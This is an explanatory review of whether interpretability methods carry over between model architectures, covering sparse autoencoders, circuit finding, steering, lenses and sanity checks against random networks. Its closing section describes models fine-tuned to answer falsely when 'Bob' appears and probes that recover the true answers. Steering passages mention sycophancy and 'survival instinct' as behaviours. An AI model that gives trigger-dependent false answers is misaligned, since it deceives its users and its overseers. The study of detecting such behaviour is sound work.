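# Evaluating interpretability methods across model architectures, training stages and modalities

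## What is being tested when a method moves to another model

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network represents and computes. Developers design the training procedure that sets a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them), but they don't specify the resulting computation, so a network can be very capable without anyone knowing how it works. Researchers have therefore built tools to search a network for recognisable concepts, trace which parts produce an answer, or alter its internal numbers and see what changes.

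Interpretability methods were developed on a small sample of networks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of the work has been on convolutional networks for images, BERT-style text models (BERT is a language encoder that Google released in 2018), and GPT-style text generators. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that the methods are still concentrated on transformers that generate text, and that most studies treat the trained model as static, examining it at a single point. The evidence for choosing between variants of a method also comes mostly from two model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

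The networks that people want to understand keep changing. Many language models now contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each activation to a few of the layer's small subnetworks, which may number 8, 256 or more. Some models don't use attention, the transformer's way of moving information between words. Others produce text by refining many positions at once, and some take images as well as text. If a result about GPT-2 holds only for GPT-2, researchers have to redo much of the work for every new design.

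### Features and how to extract them

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input position. In text, a position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of one. Transformers make activations fairly easy to study because every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Writing $h_\ell$ for that vector after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

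$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some positions to others. The multilayer perceptron $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ then transforms each position separately. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can ask how much any one of them contributed.

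A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues consider superposition a hypothesis, not an established fact, for large language models.

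The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rebuilds each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}z + b_{\mathrm{out}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction. The encoder, with weights $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and bias $b_{\mathrm{in}}$, produces the feature strengths $z$, a list usually several times longer than $h$. The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder has weights $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and bias $b_{\mathrm{out}}$, and column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the direction of feature $j$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is an average over many activations (written $\mathbb{E}_h$). Its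 first term penalises reconstruction error, and its second penalises the summed feature strengths, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Training normally holds the decoder columns at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to match. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

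An SAE belongs to one place in one model. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for several sources at once. Barez and colleagues write its loss over the layers of one model; the same form serves for several models or several checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different moments in training). With $m$ indexing the sources,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\mathrm{in}}h_m + b_{\mathrm{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_m = W^m_{\mathrm{out}}z + b^m_{\mathrm{out}},$$

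$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert\hat{h}_m-h_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j\Big(\sum_m\lVert W^m_{\mathrm{out},j}\rVert_2\Big)z_j.$$

Each source has its own activation $h_m$, encoder weights $W^m_{\mathrm{in}}$ and decoder ($W^m_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $b^m_{\mathrm{out}}$), but all sources share the strengths $z$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector $W^m_{\mathrm{out},j}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in source $m$, and the penalty multiplies each strength $z_j$ by the combined length of feature $j$'s directions across all sources. If a feature's direction has almost zero length in one source, the feature contributes almost nothing to rebuilding that source's activations, which is why people use crosscoders to look for differences between models.

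Neither tool returns a unique answer. Retraining an SAE on the same activations with different random starting weights often recovers fewer than half of the features, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent, semantically clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones tend not to. So a feature that is missing from a second model's dictionary may still be in that model.

### Circuits and the indirect-object task

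A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. It describes how the network gets to an answer, whereas features describe what the network represents. Researchers have tested circuit methods most often on indirect object identification. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

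In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, including name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated subject. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and reported that these criteria also exposed gaps in it. The task is practical to study because the answer is one token, which makes scoring simple, and an experimenter can vary the names, places and objects at will. GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on it, so researchers can study failures as well as successes. Its accuracy was 79.7 per cent in the run described in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

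To show that a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the component by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run, usually on a corrupted prompt. For the sentence above, a corrupted prompt might have Mary hand over the drink, which makes "John" the correct answer. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

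$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ are the replacement activations and $M$ is a score for the output, such as how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John". A large drop means that the components carried something the answer needed.

Faithfulness turns the procedure round. The experimenter corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. One common form is

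$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{M_C - M_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}{M_{\mathrm{clean}} - M_{\mathrm{corrupt}}},$$

where $M_C$ is the score with only circuit $C$ intact, $M_{\mathrm{clean}}$ the score of the untouched model and $M_{\mathrm{corrupt}}$ the score with everything corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Usage varies, and some researchers also require that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour. Barez and colleagues put the typical circuit at 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance explained.

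Testing every connection with its own run is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are, but the result is an approximation that can miss interactions between components.

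Steering is the intervention closest to practical use. It adds a vector to an activation during a run, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often the average activation on one kind of input minus the average on another. For example, subtracting the average for prompts that a model answers from the average for prompts that it refuses gives a direction that can raise or lower its tendency to refuse. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the output, but not how the network computed the refusal. A direction that works in one model may also do nothing useful in another.

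### How other networks pass information along

In a transformer that generates text, each position can draw directly on any earlier position through attention, and the attention weights show how strongly it does. A state-space model such as Mamba has no such weights. It processes the sequence in order and updates a hidden state of fixed size at each token, and in Mamba the token helps determine what the state keeps and what it drops. Information about "John" can reach the end of the sentence only if every update in between preserves it. Mamba's layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, which is an obvious place to apply an SAE or a steering vector, but a method that reads attention patterns has nothing to read.

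Vision encoders come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so early layers respond only to small regions and later layers combine these over larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a position, with a residual stream and attention much like a language model's. Its attention usually runs in all directions because there is no next word to predict. The output is often one summary of the whole image, so an experimenter needs a different score $M$ from the one used for "Mary" and "John".

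### Methods, findings and scores

People who ask whether interpretability "works" on a new model may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A method built for one kind of model transfers if it passes its own tests on another. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, tests this directly by running the same algorithm, a refinement of edge attribution patching, on six model families, from GPT-2 small to Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. The models differ in, among other things, how they encode word order and whether attention and the perceptron run in sequence or side by side. Each model did the indirect-object task and a second task, completing a year with a larger number. For all twelve combinations of model and task, the developers measured the effects of patching and ablation, compared the circuit with random subgraphs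 and with size-matched ones picked by magnitude, and checked stability across three resamplings of the data. They did not tune the algorithm for any family, and a run on 256 examples took between 86 and 366 seconds. Because all six models are transformers, this is good evidence of portability among transformers only.

Outside that range, a method can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts model may cause later routers to select different experts. The measured effect then mixes the activation's contribution with the effects of rerouting.

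A finding transfers when a feature or mechanism found in one model is also present in another. Suppose the algorithm returns a faithful circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the six models. That circuit may or may not include name-mover heads, because a different arrangement of heads could also produce "Mary". *CircuitKIT* treats the indirect-object circuit as independent of architecture in principle, but a faithfulness score can't confirm this because it compares a circuit only with the model it was found in.

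The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their representations also converge. They find that patterns recurring across models support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

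Comparability of scores means that the same value of a metric means the same thing on two models. Loss recovery, a standard score for SAEs, shows what can go wrong. The experimenter replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, records the model's prediction error, and computes

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{reconstructed}} - L_{\mathrm{ablated}}}{L_{\mathrm{original}} - L_{\mathrm{ablated}}},$$

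where the three losses $L$ are the errors with reconstructed, ablated and original activations. Take two invented models with an original loss of 3.0. In one, ablation raises the loss to 10.0 and the reconstruction gives 3.7. In the other, ablation raises it only to 4.0 and the reconstruction gives 3.1. Both score 0.9, yet the SAE did seven times as much damage to the first model. Swapping zero ablation for mean ablation would change both scores again, and neither number says what an SAE would score on a network with random weights.

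Faithfulness has a related weakness when a model barely prefers "Mary" to "John". The denominator $M_{\mathrm{clean}} - M_{\mathrm{corrupt}}$ is then close to zero, so small fluctuations can push the ratio well above 1 or below 0. A ranking of models by faithfulness therefore partly reflects how good they are at the task.

The three questions also depend on one another. To claim that Mamba lacks a feature, a researcher needs a method that would have found the feature in Mamba if it were there. The researcher also needs a score that means the same thing in both models to claim that Mamba has less of the feature than a transformer does.

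### When two mechanisms count as the same

Testing whether a finding transfers requires a criterion for what counts as the same mechanism in two models, and a component's position doesn't provide one. The order of the heads within a transformer layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even when they share an architecture and training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two models may correspond. The proposal borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired alike.

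The running example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, it attends from the second B to the token that followed the first B, and raises the model's probability of producing C. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position. The position holding C therefore also contains information about B, which the induction head matches to the second B. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

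Functional correspondence requires only that components in both models meet the same definition of a job, as induction heads do in models of many sizes. Developmental correspondence concerns timing. Induction heads follow similar trajectories during training, and several specialised circuits begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. Positional correspondence can be absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always about halfway up), and induction heads tend to satisfy the relative version. Relational correspondence depends on a component's partners, which for an induction head means the previous-token head. Configurational correspondence would place the heads in the same region or geometric structure of weight space, and Trott doesn't list it among the criteria that induction heads meet.

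The relational match is less impressive than the others because induction heads have it by definition. Trott thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, and that the others add confidence and detail. In his experiment on heads that attend to the preceding token, the time at which these heads appeared was much more consistent across models than their location. Comparing function across architectures requires defining a component by its effect on the output, since a definition that mentions attention weights excludes Mamba before any test is run.

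One objection is that automated tools will soon map every new model from scratch, making generalisation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the separately mapped models resemble one another. He has less of an answer to the practical problem that companies release models for their own commercial or research reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample of anything.

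Pythia, a suite of English-language transformers from the research group EleutherAI, is the nearest thing to a controlled sample. Its models range from 14 million parameters into the billions, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same public text collection, the Pile. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per model, closely spaced over the first thousand training steps, which cover about 2 billion tokens. Several of the smaller sizes also have nine additional runs with different random seeds. A researcher can therefore vary the size, seed or training stage while keeping everything else nearly fixed, but only among English-language transformers.

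## Whether the scores tell a trained network from a random one

EleutherAI also released each Pythia model at step 0, before any training. Researchers can therefore run a crude test of an interpretability score by computing it on the trained and untrained versions of a model and checking whether the results differ.

If an interpretability score doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, it can't support a comparison between models. Suppose the SAEs of two hypothetical models, A and B, score 0.80 and 0.75, so A looks slightly better. When all the models' weights are replaced with random numbers, A still scores 0.78, while B drops to 0.50. These second scores are null baselines, the scores the method gives when the network has learned nothing. Training made almost no difference to A's score, which must come mostly from something else, such as the text, the architecture or the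 SAE itself. The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints. If a model's score starts at 0.78 and ends at 0.80, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had nearly all its features before training.

The test comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some widely used kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, and the edges are in the image whatever the network has learned.

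### How a language model grades a feature

An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore get a language model to describe and grade them, which they call automated interpretability. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that runs eight tests on SAEs, use this procedure:

1. They run about two million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature is active.
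2. For each feature they take the passages with the strongest activations, add others sampled in proportion to activation, and mark the active tokens.
3. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the marked passages and writes a short description of the feature.
4. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, gets the description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order. Two have the highest activations, two come from the sample weighted by activation, and ten are random. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature.
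5. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

This version is called detection. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older and more expensive version, the judge predicts the feature's strength, and the score is how well the predictions correlate with the real values. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open Llama model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

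The same score can mean different things in different pipelines. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 on the SAEBench test if none of the ten random passages activated the feature, but 0.50 on a test set split evenly between activating and non-activating passages.

A high score means that a short description predicts when the feature fires. A feature that fires only on the word "papers" can get a nearly perfect score, and even an untrained network can distinguish "papers" from other words.

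### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, with 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and 32 active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

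- the trained model;
- the model at step 0;
- a re-randomised model, in which they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
- the same, except that they kept the trained embeddings (the table that turns each token into its starting vector) and the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions;
- a control, in which they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "papers" never looked the same twice.

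Llama 3.1 70B described and judged 100 features from each SAE, mostly by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Chance is 0.5. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

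The randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on detection, explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces) and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. Loss recovery was useless, because a random network predicts very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on reconstructions.

Randomised models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but the gap between their scores and those of trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier test at Anthropic, in which the same kind of score separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. A null baseline from a small model therefore can't replace one from a large model.

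How well the scores separate trained networks from random ones also depends on how the weights are randomised. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, most visibly in the summed feature strengths of the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this reflects the size of the weights, which training can change a lot and which their re-randomisation was designed to preserve. A metric may therefore separate step 0 from the end of training only because the size of the weights changed.

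Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the result for the two sizes tested. On Pythia-1B, deliberately poor SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions, and only four features active at a time, were clearly worse at reconstruction but got similar interpretability scores. The score was therefore insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to whether the network had been trained.

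One measure did better. For each feature $j$, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples, added up its activation on each distinct token $t$, and converted the totals into shares $p_{jt}$. The entropy of those shares,

$$H_j = -\sum_t p_{jt}\log p_{jt},$$

is zero for a feature that fires only on "papers" and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control had it at every layer. What only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had was features with high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens and one description still predicted them.

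For example, one sampled layer-20 feature of the re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A sampled layer-8 feature of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

### What a random network preserves

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the readable features. The simpler is that the input is already a mixture of sparse features, and random weights leave the mixture intact. Write an input vector as $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly tiny feature strengths, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

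$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions but not the strengths $z$, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ can look for the same features as before. This derivation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks.

The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and passed it through a two-layer perceptron with random weights. Before the perceptron, SAEs could represent this data with far fewer active features than they needed for matched Gaussian noise. After it, the difference was small, because the perceptron had made even the noise fairly sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in Pythia.

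SAE researchers mostly accepted the numbers but disagreed about how to interpret them. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest to describe. Another was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 account of an SAE trained on a random one-layer model. Many of the SAE's features were single-token, while others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts, such as some LaTeX or code. Anthropic's researchers couldn't make sense of the second kind, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone.

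The entropy results support these replies, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models. They first released the work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one that faults the metrics. They also accept that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly. For example, the word "papers" does appear in the input, and the activations do carry it.

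But this doesn't make the average score a good way to compare models. Any network that keeps the words of a text distinguishable can get much of that score, whatever its architecture and however little it has learned. Two networks given the same text may even share features for this reason alone. The problem may be smaller for other kinds of data. In an earlier study of chess models, Karvonen and other colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare the way a word like "serendipitous" is.

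### SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues followed up with a wider set of metrics. They trained top-k SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the final model and one on the step-0 model, and compared the two sets on five scores, including automated interpretability measured by detection.

Sparse probing takes a concept such as positive sentiment, finds the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it, and measures how well that feature alone classifies new texts. Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that has learned gender along with profession, because the training examples contained only male professors and female nurses. The experimenter ablates the features most closely tied to gender and computes

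$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy at recognising professions on balanced data, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features tied to one class and checks that the classifier for that class gets worse while the classifiers for other classes don't. The last score, for reconstruction, works like loss recovery but uses shifts in the model's predictions instead of its prediction errors, so it still means something on a random network.

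The trained model scored better than the random one on most of these metrics, with the largest gaps on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. It also had the better reconstruction score. It was only slightly better on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues note that they used detection while Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, which may partly explain why their results differ. The random model scored better on targeted probe perturbation.

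They warn against reading much into that last result, and the warning also applies to the scores that favour the trained model. A classifier with access to the whole residual stream reached 94 per cent accuracy on the probing tasks in the trained model and 84 per cent in the random one. Some tasks involve identifying the language of a document or the programming language of code, which is often clear from individual words. This ten-point gap exists without any SAE, so a higher probing score on the trained model may only reflect better activations. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both measure changes in the accuracy of such classifiers, so a one-point change isn't comparable between the two models.

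Still, the weaker classifiers don't obviously explain why the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation. A classifier that starts at a lower accuracy can lose less accuracy before it reaches chance, which should keep the score down. The random model may have scored higher because features tied to single words are easy to remove without side effects. If so, simpler features would get higher scores.

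Comparing each SAE with the raw activations of its own model is more informative. The random model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, classifiers that read the residual stream directly, so they added nothing on these tasks. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and from metrics that Karvonen and colleagues designed for comparing SAEs on the same network.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

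Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Testing whether it depends on what the SAE learned requires a trained network and an SAE with random parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which activations excite each feature stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change as long as their cosine similarity to their starting values stays at 0.8 or more.

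They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In their main comparison, at layer 12 of Gemma with about 160 active features, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

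Those figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline achieves all of them:

| SAE (BatchTopK, a top-k variant) | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
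| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

"Match" somewhat overstates the result. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests over both models, with three seeds per condition. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder came close to the ordinary SAE, but only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

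The scores also have floors well above zero. Guessing gets 0.50 on sparse probing, and an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5 on causal editing because it leaves the other facts alone. One frozen decoder on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still got 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE was close to 0.5. The near-ties in these two settings show mainly that none of the SAEs edited the model well. At layer 12, the soft-frozen decoder got 0.73, far above the floor, so its tie with the trained SAE there does show that it edited the model equally well.

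The randomness of that baseline is debatable. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature's direction falling within reach of one of the 73,728 restricted directions is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only an exact match. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The decoder's freedom to learn therefore doesn't seem to account for most of its performance.

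The frozen decoder isn't wholly arbitrary either, because its best version draws directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. When every direction is equally likely instead, its probing score falls from 0.69 to 0.67. Every baseline also uses activations from a trained network, and half of its SAE is trained normally. If those activations already group related contexts together, even a random direction will pick out some coherent groups. The high scores are therefore compatible with rich structure in Gemma, but they count against inferring from a good score that an SAE's individual features are the ones the model uses.

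Korznikov and colleagues respond to the objection that features work in groups and so need not be meaningful alone. They note that researchers label and steer features individually, and that probing with five features gives the trained SAEs a lead of only 3 to 8 per cent over the best baseline. At layer 12 of Gemma, though, the lead is larger with five features than with one, which mildly supports the objection.

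To test whether SAEs recover known features, they also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, the plain top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

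When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. Top-k's result shows that the problem was solvable. The artificial data has more active features per dimension than Gemma, with 20 in 100 dimensions against about 160 in 2,304. Its features also occur independently, unlike those in real text. Top-k's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one.

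## Applying transformer methods to recurrent and other architectures

The SAE baselines in the last section all came from transformers. By 2024, two recurrent neural networks (RNNs), Mamba and RWKV, could predict text about as well as transformers of the same size, so researchers had reason to ask whether their interpretability methods would also work on these models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports an early test of three methods. Each reads from or writes to the residual stream, which these RNNs also have, so the methods needed almost no changes. The test is fairly lenient because it covers the part of the network that the architectures share.

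### Steering through the residual stream and the state

Contrastive activation addition is steering with a difference of averages. The prompts are multiple-choice questions in pairs. One prompt in each pair ends with the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal, and the other ends with the opposite letter. At layer $\ell$ the steering vector is

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z],$$

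where $h_\ell$ is the activation at the answer letter and $z$ marks the prompts that show the behaviour. The experimenter multiplies $v_\ell$ by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds it to the residual stream.

The best-controlled comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer. Both were trained on the SlimPajama text collection, and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat data. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model. Paulo and colleagues also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7b-chat, which differ in training as well as architecture. RWKV responded less on some behaviours but more consistently, whereas stronger steering didn't always produce a larger effect in Llama.

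These numbers show that steering works on recurrent models, but they are a poor measure of which model is easier to steer. Activations differ in size between models, so a multiplier of 3 isn't equally strong in each. The reported effect at each multiplier also comes from the layer that responded most, which favours models with erratic responses. The results lack a null baseline. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the 0.15 effect any vector of that size could produce.

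In recurrent models, researchers can also intervene on the state. A transformer's steering vector normally must be added at every token the model generates, but a change to a recurrent state can persist by itself. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the state $s_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$, a method they called state steering. It worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Using both vectors usually had a slightly larger effect than using either alone, though less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because steering the activations already changes the state. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination did slightly worse.

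They also tried state steering on free text, with RWKV and the prompt "Tell me a story about dogs". They took the state after "Use French", subtracted the state after "Write in English", and added half the difference once, just before the response. The model wrote a story in French about a dog called Harry. A vector for the style of text messages worked less well. At strength 1 it produced a message about new AirPods, and at strength 2 the whole response was "U ok?". These are selected examples without scores, so they don't show how often the method works.

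### Reading predictions from the middle layers

The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's own final steps to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ turns it into a score for every possible next token. Middle layers may encode information differently from the last layer, so the tuned lens first applies a linear map and offset, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, trained to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final prediction.

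Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3B and compared them with lenses for Pythia. All these models were trained on the Pile. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba's lenses did worse than the others at the same relative depth. Unlike the other models, Mamba uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into predictions, so its early layers decode to the token that the model has just read. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap, in which case the gap may not mean that recurrence delays the prediction. Their explanation is more convincing for the logit lens than for the tuned lens, which could in principle learn to correct for the shared matrix.

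### Recovering answers that a model was trained to get wrong

For the third method, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B separately on each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to give systematically false answers when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read the residual stream, on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers as Alice would, 0 means it ranks them as Bob would, and 0.5 is chance.

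They used the same probes to build an anomaly detector. It collects the probe's outputs from all layers, measures how far they lie from those for easy "Alice" questions, and uses the distance to tell hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones. The averages over tasks were:

| Probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
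| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
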